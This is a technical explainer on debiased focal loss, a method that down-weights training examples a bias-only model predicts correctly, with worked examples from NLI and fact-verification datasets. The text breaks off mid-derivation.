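# Debiased focal loss: down-weighting training examples that a bias-only model predicts correctly

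## Annotation artifacts and the test sets that expose them

Debiased focal loss is a loss function for training text classifiers on datasets where a superficial pattern predicts many of the labels. It comes from work on natural language inference and fact verification. In 2018 and 2019, several groups found such patterns in the largest datasets for both tasks. They called them annotation artifacts, meaning patterns left by the way people wrote or labelled the examples. A model can use an artifact to predict labels without the reasoning the task should test. It then does well on test data with the same artifact but can fail badly on other data.

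### The two tasks and their datasets

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if it may or may not be true. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) gives the premise "Kids work at computers with a teacher's help" and the hypothesis "There is no teacher in the room". The label is contradiction, and a model should need both sentences to determine it, because a premise about an empty classroom would entail the same hypothesis.

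Most NLI research of the period relied on two corpora, SNLI and MNLI. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The three labels are therefore almost equally common, and random guessing is right about a third of the time. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure for MNLI, whose 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten genres of written and spoken English. Only five of the genres occur in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" evaluation set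 from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses both corpora as benchmarks for large language models.

Fact verification has the same structure, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. The evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not settle it. The standard dataset, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating them or by swapping one person or place for another. In a separate step, annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia without knowing which sentence it came from. The full task also requires a system to find the evidence, but research on artifacts mostly uses claims already paired with evidence.

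### How the artifacts arise

The SNLI workers wrote an average of 230 hypotheses each, and people with that much to write find shortcuts. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, attribute the link between "not" and the contradiction label to workers doing this to save time.

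In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured which words are associated with each label. Entailed hypotheses tend to contain generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors", which workers substituted for specific words in the caption such as "dog" and "beach". Neutral hypotheses tend to add detail, such as "tall", "sad" or a purpose clause. Contradictions tend to contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", as well as "sleeping", because sleeping rules out the activities that captions describe. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions, whose sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick". Length also correlates with the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60 per cent of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

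A single word in an SNLI hypothesis can strongly predict the label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) report that "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the hypotheses they counted, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" 108 times, 88 per cent of them in contradictions. But Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the most predictive words cover a small share of the data, so the artifact consists of many weak patterns, and deleting a short list of words would not remove it.

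Researchers can measure the whole collection by training a classifier that never sees the premise. If the task required both sentences, this classifier could do little better than always giving the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs, while Poliak and colleagues used a recurrent neural network.

| Accuracy (%) | Commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
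|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The two groups worked independently and used quite different classifiers, yet their results were within three points of each other, which suggests that the results depend more on the data than on the method. Not every NLI dataset has this problem. Poliak and colleagues tested ten, and on four of them the hypothesis-only model did no better than always predicting the most common label. The gains over that baseline were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people were asked to write the hypotheses.

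FEVER has the same fault. Thorne and colleagues noticed in trials that most annotators struggled to negate a claim in any way other than adding "not". They changed the interface to discourage this, but the habit persisted. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83 per cent of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in claims labelled "refutes", although only about a fifth of the training claims have that label. For "yet to" the share was 90 per cent. BERT reached 61.7 per cent accuracy from the claims alone, where guessing gives 33.3. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 61.5 per cent for the related model RoBERTa, compared with 88.9 per cent when the evidence is included.

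Most of the claim-only model's advantage must come from the wording of the claims rather than from facts learned in pretraining on Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training a smaller claim-only network twice, once with pretrained word representations and once with random ones, which carry no knowledge of the world. Accuracy fell only from 57.3 to 54.1 per cent with the random representations.

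### Word overlap

A second kind of artifact involves both the premise and the hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect it. Workers often made an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, according to Gururangan and colleagues, 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of neutral and contradicting ones. A model can learn the rule that heavy word overlap means entailment.

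The overlap rule predicts entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. It correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) measured how often the MNLI training data would correct a model that relied on this rule. Among pairs with full overlap, they found 2,158 that fit the rule and 261 that break it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can fit them by keeping the rule and adding an exception for negation.

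### Test sets without the artifact

Ordinary test sets don't reveal a model's reliance on annotation artifacts, because they come from the same workers and the same instructions as the training data. Accuracy on these sets is called in-distribution accuracy, while out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on data where the artifact is absent, balanced across the labels, or reversed. He and colleagues define this shift as a change in how the artifact relates to the label, so words that signaled a label in training may be just as common in the new data but no longer go with that label.

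A different dataset can contain some of the same artifacts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and measured how well it ranked the labels on several datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.85 on SNLI and still scored 0.63 on both MNLI and SICK, a dataset made by a different method. It dropped to 0.51 only on JOCI, a dataset of common-sense inferences. Averaging over many datasets helps. In *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark* (2020), the same group took a hypothesis-only model with 66.9 per cent accuracy on SNLI and got 45.8 per cent across 14 other test sets, slightly worse than always guessing the most common label. BERT fell from 90.6 to 62.2 per cent. That drop reflects every other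 difference between the datasets as well as the loss of the artifact, so researchers also built test sets that each target one artifact.

Gururangan and colleagues ran their own hypothesis-only classifier on the SNLI and MNLI test examples, then labelled the ones it got right "easy" and the rest "hard". A model that made the same guesses as that classifier would score 100 per cent on the easy part and zero on the hard part. A different classifier would, however, give a different hard subset. The best NLI model they tested scored 93.4 per cent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 per cent on the hard part. It was evidently using more than the hypothesis, but its overall score of 86.5 per cent overstated its ability. The labels of the MNLI test sets are not public, so Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues repeated the sorting on the MNLI development sets to get hard subsets they could score themselves.

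**HANS.** McCoy and colleagues wrote this test set against the overlap rule. It covers three versions of the rule, each narrower than the one before:

- the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words;
- it entails any unbroken stretch of itself ("The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced");
- it entails any complete phrase or clause inside it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept").

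For each version of the rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were hard to tell apart in these sentences. A model that follows the rule always answers "entailment", so it is right on exactly half the examples, the same as chance. Accuracy should therefore be read separately for each label. All four models that they trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on the entailment examples but mostly scored under 10 per cent on the non-entailment ones. Among the non-entailment examples, BERT scored 39 per cent on one type of sentence ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist", so "The actor saw the doctor") and zero on those where the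 subject and object were swapped.

To build FEVER-Symmetric, Schuster and colleagues started from 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote a second pair by hand for each, with the same label but the opposite facts. For example, one original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its evidence supports this. In the new pair, he is American in both the claim and the evidence. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, both labelled "refutes". The full set has 956 pairs, and every claim appears once with "supports" and once with "refutes". A classifier that uses only the claim must give the same answer both times, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50 per cent.

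That guarantee holds only for the complete set. Schuster and colleagues reported scores on the generated pairs without the originals, and a shortcut is most likely to be right on the originals, so a claim-only model can score below 50 per cent. This may be why a deliberately weak model in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) scored 69.4 per cent on the FEVER development set and only 43.1 on the symmetric test. BERT scored 86.2 per cent on the supported and refuted claims of the ordinary development set and 58.3 on the generated pairs. The set is small, and the notes to the public release, *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset*, warn of random variation between runs. The release also includes a newer version with 708 development pairs, for tuning, and 712 test pairs.

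### From the loss function to a remedy

Why do models take the shortcut when the full answer is in front of them? Part of the explanation lies in the quantity that training minimises. A classifier computes a score u_k for each label k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that are all positive and add up to 1:

p_k = exp(u_k) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

The cross-entropy loss on one example is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct label y. The loss is 0.11 when p_y is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over all examples, weighted equally. A rule that is right for most examples lowers the average a lot, and once the model predicts those examples with confidence, they add almost nothing to the loss. That leaves only the few examples that break the rule to push the model towards comparing the sentences.

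Gururangan and colleagues had doubts about removing artifacts by deleting the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which is a new artifact. The easy examples also contain real inferences that a model still has to learn, such as that a dog is an animal. The problem is the skewed mixture of examples rather than an error in any one of them. The researchers thought it better to balance the artifacts across the labels than to remove them.

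In 2019 three groups proposed related training methods that discourage a model from relying on shortcuts, without changing the dataset. Each trains a bias-only model to predict the label from the suspected shortcut alone, then uses its predictions to adjust the training of the main model. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He and colleagues train the bias-only model first and then train the main model in combination with it. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson train the two together. *Simple but Effective Techniques to Reduce Dataset Biases* (Karimi and Henderson, 2019) was presented in a talk that November, and the paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2020. It proposes two methods. The product of experts resembles the other two groups' methods. Debiased focal loss multiplies the main model's cross-entropy on each example by a factor that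 shrinks towards zero as the bias-only model's probability for the correct label approaches 1.

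## Building a bias-only model for a known artifact

For each training example, debiased focal loss needs p_b, the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. The bias-only model is an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy, and it differs from the main model mainly in having much less information to work with. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues assume that developers have no data from outside the training distribution, so someone has to identify the artifact in advance and design the bias-only model around it. Design mistakes affect the example weights, because a poorly designed model may give a low p_b to examples that fit the artifact, which then keep their influence, or a high p_b to examples that require real inference, from which the main model then learns very little.

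### Choosing the input

Clark and colleagues suggest looking for features that correlate with the label in the training data but are known not to in the test data. When the artifact is in the wording of one sentence in a pair, the easiest way to isolate it is to give the bias-only model only that sentence. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use the hypothesis without the premise for SNLI and MNLI, and the claim without the evidence for FEVER. This method doesn't require a list of suspicious words, which helps when the artifact consists of many weak patterns.

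Word overlap needs a different design, because a model that received both sentences in full could learn the task itself. For HANS, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore reduce each pair to a few hand-made features:

- whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis;
- whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise;
- whether the hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse tree, meaning a complete phrase or clause within it;
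- the number of words the two sentences share, divided by the length of the premise;
- the minimum, mean and maximum of a similarity score between BERT's vectors for the two sentences.

For example, the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" contains all three words of the hypothesis "The actor danced" in an unbroken stretch, so the answer to the first two questions is yes. The answer to the third is no, because "the actor" belongs to the phrase about the doctor. The share of overlapping words is three out of six. These features don't record who danced, so a model trained on them will probably give the wrong answer, "entailment". A training example like this would get a low p_b and keep most of its weight.

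These features can't separate neutral from contradiction. High overlap suggests entailment, but low overlap doesn't indicate which of the other two labels applies. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give neutral and contradiction equal weight in the bias-only loss, so that the model mainly learns to distinguish entailment from the other two, and they count both as non-entailment when testing on HANS. Clark and colleagues force their model to give neutral and contradiction equal probability. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, merge the two labels to train the bias-only model and then divide the probability of non-entailment between them.

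Dividing the non-entailment probability equally between contradiction and neutral raises the weights of examples with those labels. Suppose the bias-only model gives a low-overlap pair a 90 per cent chance of being non-entailment, and the correct label is contradiction. Half of 0.9 makes p_b 0.45. With the focusing parameter γ at 2, the value Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues normally use, the weight (1 − p_b)^γ is 0.30. Without the division, p_b would be 0.9 and the weight 0.01, even though the main model still has to learn from such pairs how a contradiction differs from a neutral hypothesis.

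Features can also be tailored to a particular test set, which makes results harder to interpret because some of the gain can come from knowing how the set was built. Clark and colleagues tested this on SQuAD, a dataset where each answer is a span of text in a passage. Each test passage contained an added sentence, written to resemble the question and mislead the model. One bias-only model scored each sentence by the distinctive words it shared with the question. Another did the same but ignored pronouns and numbers, because the added sentences never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. With a product of experts, the main model's score rose from 42.5 to 44.4 using the general version and to 47.2 using the tailored one.

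### Choosing the size

The published bias-only classifiers are small. When BERT is the main model, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use a classifier with layers of 768, 384 and 192 hidden units for the hypothesis or claim alone. It has at most about a million weights, compared with BERT's 110 million, but it takes its input from BERT's encoder and so benefits from BERT's representation of the sentence. For the HANS features, they use two layers of 6 units each, or roughly a hundred weights. Clark and colleagues use a linear classifier for a similar set of features.

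A bias-only model that is too small can't fit the artifact. Its p_b stays near one third on most three-way examples, so the weights are nearly equal and the main model trains much as it would with plain cross-entropy. If the bias-only model is too large, the harm depends on its input. A hypothesis-only network can't compare the two sentences, but it can memorise individual training examples. A network that reads both sentences can learn real inference, and it then gives a high p_b to the examples that would have taught the main model the task.

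The capacity of a bias-only model matters most when its input is unrestricted. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) describes a compromise in which the smaller model does well on its own but has at most half the parameters of the larger one. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) proposes an even weaker network, capable only of trivial solutions, which should be confident mainly where there is a shortcut. Such weak models can be used when nobody has identified the artifact. For a known artifact, restricting the input is safer because it limits what a model of any size can learn.

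### Training together or beforehand

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models at once. On each batch, both models make predictions, and p_b sets the weight of each example. They then update the bias-only model with its own cross-entropy and the main model with the weighted loss. The weighted loss must not also update the bias-only model. This loss shrinks as p_b rises, and shrinks most on examples where the main model does badly, so training would raise p_b on hard examples that should keep their weight.

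When the two models share an encoder, the part of the network that turns text into vectors, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also limit what the bias-only loss can change. Backpropagation, which computes how each parameter should change to reduce a loss, normally runs from the output back through the encoder. For the bias-only loss, they stop it before the encoder, so that loss changes only the bias-only classifier's own layers.

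If gradients from the bias-only loss were not blocked from the shared encoder, they would train it to produce hypothesis vectors that predict the label on their own. They would do this at full weight on every example, since the down-weighting applies only to the main model's loss. The main model uses the same vectors, so it could easily rely on the shortcut. Discarding the bias-only model after training would not help, because the shortcut would remain in the encoder. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) also blocks these gradients in a version of debiased focal loss for reducing gender and racial bias.

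Clark and colleagues, like He and colleagues, instead train the bias-only model beforehand and freeze it, so the example weights are in place from the first batch. In joint training, the bias-only model starts untrained and gives each of three labels a probability of about one third, so all examples have roughly the same weight at first and the main model in effect starts with plain cross-entropy. Freezing also lets developers inspect the probabilities and correct them, for example by temperature scaling, before they affect the main model. Xiong and colleagues left joint training out of their analysis because the bias-only model's influence is hard to quantify there. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues justify joint training by its convenience.

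In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tried debiased focal loss on both schedules. Their bias-only model for this comparison was TinyBERT, a version of BERT with 4.4 million parameters, and it received both sentences. The table gives the main model's mean accuracy and standard deviation over five runs. The HANS rows cover only non-entailment examples.

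| Training data | Test data | Frozen beforehand (%) | Trained together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | HANS, same words | 75.3 ± 4.8 | 74.0 ± 5.8 |
| MNLI | HANS, unbroken stretch | 45.9 ± 6.9 | 57.6 ± 9.6 |
| SNLI | HANS, same words | 55.7 ± 8.7 | 69.4 ± 8.2 |
| SNLI | HANS, unbroken stretch | 6.9 ± 4.3 | 13.6 ± 6.7 |
| SNLI | SNLI hard | 80.5 ± 0.9 | 80.1 ± 0.6 |
| MNLI | MNLI hard | 76.5 ± 0.0 | 75.6 ± 0.4 |
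| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | 62.2 ± 3.9 | 60.5 ± 2.5 |

Joint training did better on three of the four HANS comparisons and slightly worse everywhere else. The HANS results vary a lot between runs, and some of the difference may come from γ, which was 2 for the frozen version and 1 for the joint version. Neither version is clearly better, so the practical advantages of freezing probably matter more than these differences.

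### Keeping memorised examples out of the weights

The bias-only model usually trains on the same examples it later scores. If it has memorised some of them, p_b will be too high for them, which is most harmful on examples that contradict the bias.

Suppose 100 training hypotheses contain "not", and 80 of them are contradictions. A bias-only model that has learned only this pattern gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two labels 0.1. With γ = 1, the 80 contradictions get a weight of 0.2 each, or 16 in total, and the other 20 examples get 0.9 each, or 18 in total, so the two groups have nearly equal weight. If the model has instead memorised all 100 examples and gives every correct label 0.9, every example gets a weight of 0.1. The totals are then 8 and 2, which is the same four-to-one imbalance as in the unweighted data.

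Clark and colleagues raise the problem of memorisation in a footnote, but say that bias-only models are typically too simple for it to matter. That is plausible for a classifier with a handful of features, but less so for a network that reads whole sentences. Xiong and colleagues report 63.8 per cent accuracy on the MNLI training data for a recurrent hypothesis-only model, while the recurrent model of Poliak and colleagues reached only 55.5 per cent on the matched evaluation set. Memorisation would produce a gap like this, but the eight-point difference is only suggestive because the two networks differ.

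Out-of-fold prediction avoids the problem. Developers divide the training set into, say, five parts, train a bias-only model on four of them, and use it to predict the labels of the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every p_b comes from a model that never trained on that example. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes the general procedure and notes that each model trains on less data, only 80 per cent of the examples with five parts. With hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, that should matter little for a common artifact. Training the five models also takes little compute, since they are small.

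The AFLite algorithm from *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) is a precedent, though it deletes predictable examples instead of down-weighting them. It trains linear classifiers on many random portions of a dataset and scores each example's predictability using only the classifiers that did not train on it.

Out-of-fold prediction requires training the bias-only model beforehand. Joint training has some protection against memorisation, because on the first pass the model predicts each example before training on it, so memorisation affects p_b only from the second pass onwards. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train for 3 passes with BERT but for 20 with InferSent, an older recurrent model, which leaves much more time for memorisation.

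### Combining several artifacts

MNLI contains both hypothesis artifacts and word overlap, so one bias-only model may not be enough. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train a separate model for each artifact and average the outputs. In their notation, these outputs are the scores before the softmax, so the softmax converts their average into probabilities. They decided against a single classifier that receives all the features because it could learn relations between them. For instance, it might learn that a "not" copied from the premise usually goes with entailment, which is closer to real inference than to a shortcut.

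Consider the premise "The shop is not open and the street is empty" and the hypothesis "The shop is not open". The correct label is entailment. A hypothesis-only model might predict contradiction because of "not", while an overlap model predicts entailment:

| Label | Hypothesis-only model | Overlap model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (correct) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
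| Contradiction | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The last column is the softmax of the two models' average log probability for each label. Averaging the probabilities directly would give entailment a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.53. With γ at 2, the example would have a weight of 0.81 under the hypothesis-only model, 0.01 under the overlap model, and 0.22 under the combined model. The combined weight falls between the other two because the example contradicts one artifact and fits the other.

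The rule works less well when only one artifact is present. Suppose the overlap model still gives entailment 0.90, but the hypothesis has no words that hint at the label, so the hypothesis-only model gives each label one third. The combined p_b is 0.68, and the weight rises from 0.01 to 0.10 because of a model that adds no information. Each further uninformative model would raise the weight again. The joint product of experts avoids this problem because it multiplies the probabilities, and multiplying every label's probability by one third changes nothing after normalisation. Even so, joint debiased focal loss improved accuracy on both HANS and the hard MNLI subset.

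### Removing the artifact from the encoder

An older approach tries to remove the artifact from the main model's internal representation. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) adds a hypothesis-only classifier to an NLI model as an adversary. The classifier learns to predict the label from the encoded hypothesis, and the encoder learns to make it fail. The encoder receives the gradient of the bias-only loss with its sign reversed, whereas in debiased focal loss the main model's encoder receives no gradient from that loss.

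Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reject adversarial training because the features that a hypothesis-only model uses can also be necessary for the task. A model can use the word "not" as a shortcut to predicting contradiction, but it also needs the word to judge "The shop is not open". They point to the hard subset of SNLI, where the adversarially trained model scored 66.3 per cent, their own InferSent baseline 68.9, and debiased focal loss 73.1. They took the adversarial score from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the method. On the ordinary test set, debiased focal loss lowered InferSent's accuracy by almost 11 points, while adversarial training lowered it by less than one.

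Results from other studies are inconclusive. *HypoNLI* (2020) found that adversarial training was feasible for NLI models that encode each sentence as a separate vector, when it was guided by known artifact patterns. Orgad and Belinkov compared their version of debiased focal loss with INLP, a non-adversarial method that deletes the directions in a trained encoder's vectors from which a linear classifier can predict race or gender. When the language model DeBERTa was used to classify the sentiment of tweets, INLP reduced racial bias more but cut accuracy from 77.5 to 63.3 per cent, while debiased focal loss kept it at 76.6. INLP was more accurate at predicting occupations from biographies, at 85.2 per cent against 82.9.

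Removal is also hard to verify, because even if one classifier can't recover the artifact from the encoder, another may be able to. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) therefore uses several adversaries at once, then freezes the encoder, trains 20 new classifiers to recover the artifact, and reports the best result. Debiased focal loss is not designed to remove the artifact from the encoder. Mendelson and Belinkov found that word overlap was usually easier to extract from the encoder after debiasing than after ordinary training, even though the main model's predictions depended on it less.

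## Computing each example's weight

Debiased focal loss affects the main model only through the weight on each training example. The weight's formula comes from focal loss, which computer vision researchers use when one class vastly outnumbers the others.

### From focal loss to debiased focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, trained a model that finds objects in photographs by checking about 100,000 locations in each one. Almost all of these locations contain only background. The model soon learns to recognise background, so the loss at each of these locations is small, but there are so many that together they swamp the few locations with an object. Focal loss shrinks the loss on examples the model already classifies well. If p is the model's own probability for the correct label, the loss on one example is

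−(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ at 2, the factor (1 − p)^γ divides the cross-entropy by 100 when p is 0.9, but by at most 4 when p is 0.5 or less. No theory requires this exact formula. Lin and colleagues also tried another with a similar shape, and it scored 33.8 on their detection benchmark. Focal loss scored 34.0 and cross-entropy 31.1, so they concluded that the exact form is not crucial. Focal loss is still a familiar remedy for imbalanced classes, and *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) describes it alongside weights based on the size of each class.

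Focal loss is less suited to annotation artifacts, because p can be high whether or not the model used an artifact. For example, an NLI model might give contradiction a probability of 0.9 for the hypothesis "There is no teacher in the room" by comparing it with the premise or by relying on the word "no". Focal loss reduces the example's weight equally in both cases. It also reduces the weight only once the model is confident, and by then the model may already have learned the shortcut.

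Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues keep the formula but compute the factor from the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, p_b. With p_m as the main model's probability for that label, the loss over N examples is

L = −(1/N) Σ (1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

Their preprint omits the minus sign, which must be a misprint, since minimising the loss without it would drive p_m towards zero. Mendelson and Belinkov give the formula with the minus sign.

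Orgad and Belinkov's BLIND method shares features with both losses. An auxiliary classifier takes the main model's internal vector for an example and predicts whether the main model will get that example right, according to the documentation of *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package that includes BLIND. This predicted probability of success replaces p_b. The weight therefore depends on the main model's performance, as in focal loss, but a second classifier estimates that performance.

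### The gradient

The effect of a weight is easiest to see in the gradient, which determines how training changes the main model's scores. Write u_k for the main model's score for label k, m_k for the probability it gives that label, and t_k for the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Under cross-entropy, the derivative of one example's loss with respect to u_k is m_k − t_k. Under debiased focal loss it is

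(1 − p_b)^γ (m_k − t_k)

Training therefore raises the correct label's score in proportion to (1 − p_b)^γ (1 − p_m). The weight, (1 − p_b)^γ, scales an example's update without changing its direction. Because the weight is never above 1, the update is never larger than under cross-entropy.

Focal loss has a more complicated gradient because its weight changes with the main model. Raising p lowers both the cross-entropy and the factor in front of it, and this adds a term to the pull on the correct label's score:

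(1 − p)^γ (1 − p − γ p log p)

Since log p is negative, the extra term strengthens the pull. When γ is 2 and p is 0.1, the pull is 1.10 under focal loss and 0.90 under cross-entropy. Debiased focal loss lacks this term because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues treat p_b as a constant when they update the main model.

The weight in debiased focal loss also does not depend on the main model's mistakes. Suppose p_b is 0.9 but the main model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.05. Cross-entropy would pull that label's score up with a strength of 0.95, and debiased focal loss with γ at 2 reduces this to about 0.01. The main model then gets almost no correction on an example it gets badly wrong. This is a problem when an example that the bias-only model predicts correctly also contains a real inference that the main model has yet to learn.

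Other methods let the weight depend on both models. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) adapts an earlier scheme called Learning from Failure, and divides the biased model's loss on an example by the sum of the two models' losses. If both are cross-entropy losses, an example with p_b at 0.9 has a weight of 0.03 when the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.05. The weight rises to 0.5 once the main model also reaches 0.9. The example in the last paragraph therefore still gets a low weight, because the main model's loss on it is much higher than the biased model's.

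### The weights in a small training set

Consider 1,000 training examples with three labels. The bias-only model gives the correct label 0.9 on 600 examples that fit the artifact. On another 300 it finds no clue and gives each label one third. The last 100 contradict the artifact, and it gives the correct label 0.05. With γ at 2, the weights are:

| p_b | Examples | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of weight (%) |
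|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 0.01 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 1/3 | 300 | 0.44 | 133.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.90 | 90.3 | 39.3 |

The 100 bias-contradicting examples go from 10 per cent of the training signal to about 39 per cent, while the 600 that fit the artifact contribute almost nothing. Most of the remaining weight is on examples that the artifact does not help to predict.

Those middle examples still lose more than half their weight. With three labels, chance is one third and the weight is 0.44. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues write that when an example is unbiased and the bias-only model does poorly, p_b is small, the factor is "close to 1" and the loss is unaffected. This is true when p_b is 0.05, but not when it is at chance. The weight at chance would be 0.25 with two labels and 0.81 with ten, so the effect of a given γ depends on the number of labels.

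An uninformative hypothesis gets a weight of 0.44 instead of 1, but the ratios between weights matter more than their absolute size. An example at chance still counts 44 times as much as one with p_b at 0.9, and about half as much as one with p_b at 0.05. The loss divides by the number of examples, not by their total weight, so the average weight of 0.23 here acts like a lower learning rate in plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning BERT, largely cancels a constant factor like this.

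Unequal weights also make the training set effectively smaller. The effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, estimates how many equally weighted examples would give an average of the same precision. Here it is about 374, so the gradient is roughly as noisy as it would be with more than 60 per cent of the training examples removed. This is probably acceptable for a corpus of half a million pairs, but it may not be for a dataset of a few thousand.

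### How a product of experts differs

The product of experts puts the bias-only model's probabilities into the prediction itself. If b_k is the bias-only model's probability for label k, the combined probability is

c_k = b_k m_k / Σ_j b_j m_j

Training minimises the cross-entropy of this combined prediction, and developers then use the main model alone. The derivative of the loss with respect to the main model's score u_k is c_k − t_k, so the gradient for the correct label shrinks as the combined prediction for that label approaches 1.

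The next table gives the pull on the correct label's score when the main model assigns each label a probability of one third, as it might early in training. Again, γ is 2.

| Bias-only model's prediction | Cross-entropy | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the correct label | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| One third on each label | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 on a wrong label, 0.05 on the correct one | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

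Both methods reduce the influence of the example that fits the artifact, though debiased focal loss reduces it far more. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues write that the product of experts reduces the gradient only when both models are capturing the bias, but the table shows a sharp reduction even when the main model is undecided. A uniform bias-only prediction cancels out and leaves the pull at 0.67.

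In the last row, the product of experts has a stronger pull than cross-entropy. The bias-only model's error lowers the combined probability of the correct label from one third to 0.05, and the main model has to compensate. The extra pull persists after the main model has learned the example. If the main model gives the correct label 0.98 and each of the others 0.01, the pull is still 0.16, compared with 0.02 under cross-entropy. Debiased focal loss can only reduce an example's weight, so examples that contradict the bias gain influence only because other examples lose more weight.

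The product of experts also uses the bias-only model's whole prediction, while debiased focal loss uses only the probability that model assigns to the correct label. In the last row, the product of experts applies a downward push of 0.90 to the wrong label that the artifact suggests and 0.05 to the other wrong label. Debiased focal loss applies a push of 0.30 to each.

Clark and colleagues added a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. The token matched the correct label only 3 per cent of the time, so it nearly always ruled out one of the three labels. A bias-only model given only the token assigned the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example. The weights, 1 − p_b, were therefore nearly equal, and the reweighted model did poorly when the token became random. Raising γ to 2 would change most of the weights from about 0.5 to about 0.25, so they would still be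 nearly equal. In a product of experts, the bias-only model has already ruled out the token's label, so the main model gains little from learning to do the same.

### The model that each loss aims at

The product of experts has a probabilistic justification, which Clark and colleagues set out. Divide the information in an example x into the artifact, x_b, and everything else, x_s. Assume that the two are independent once the label is known. Bayes' rule then gives

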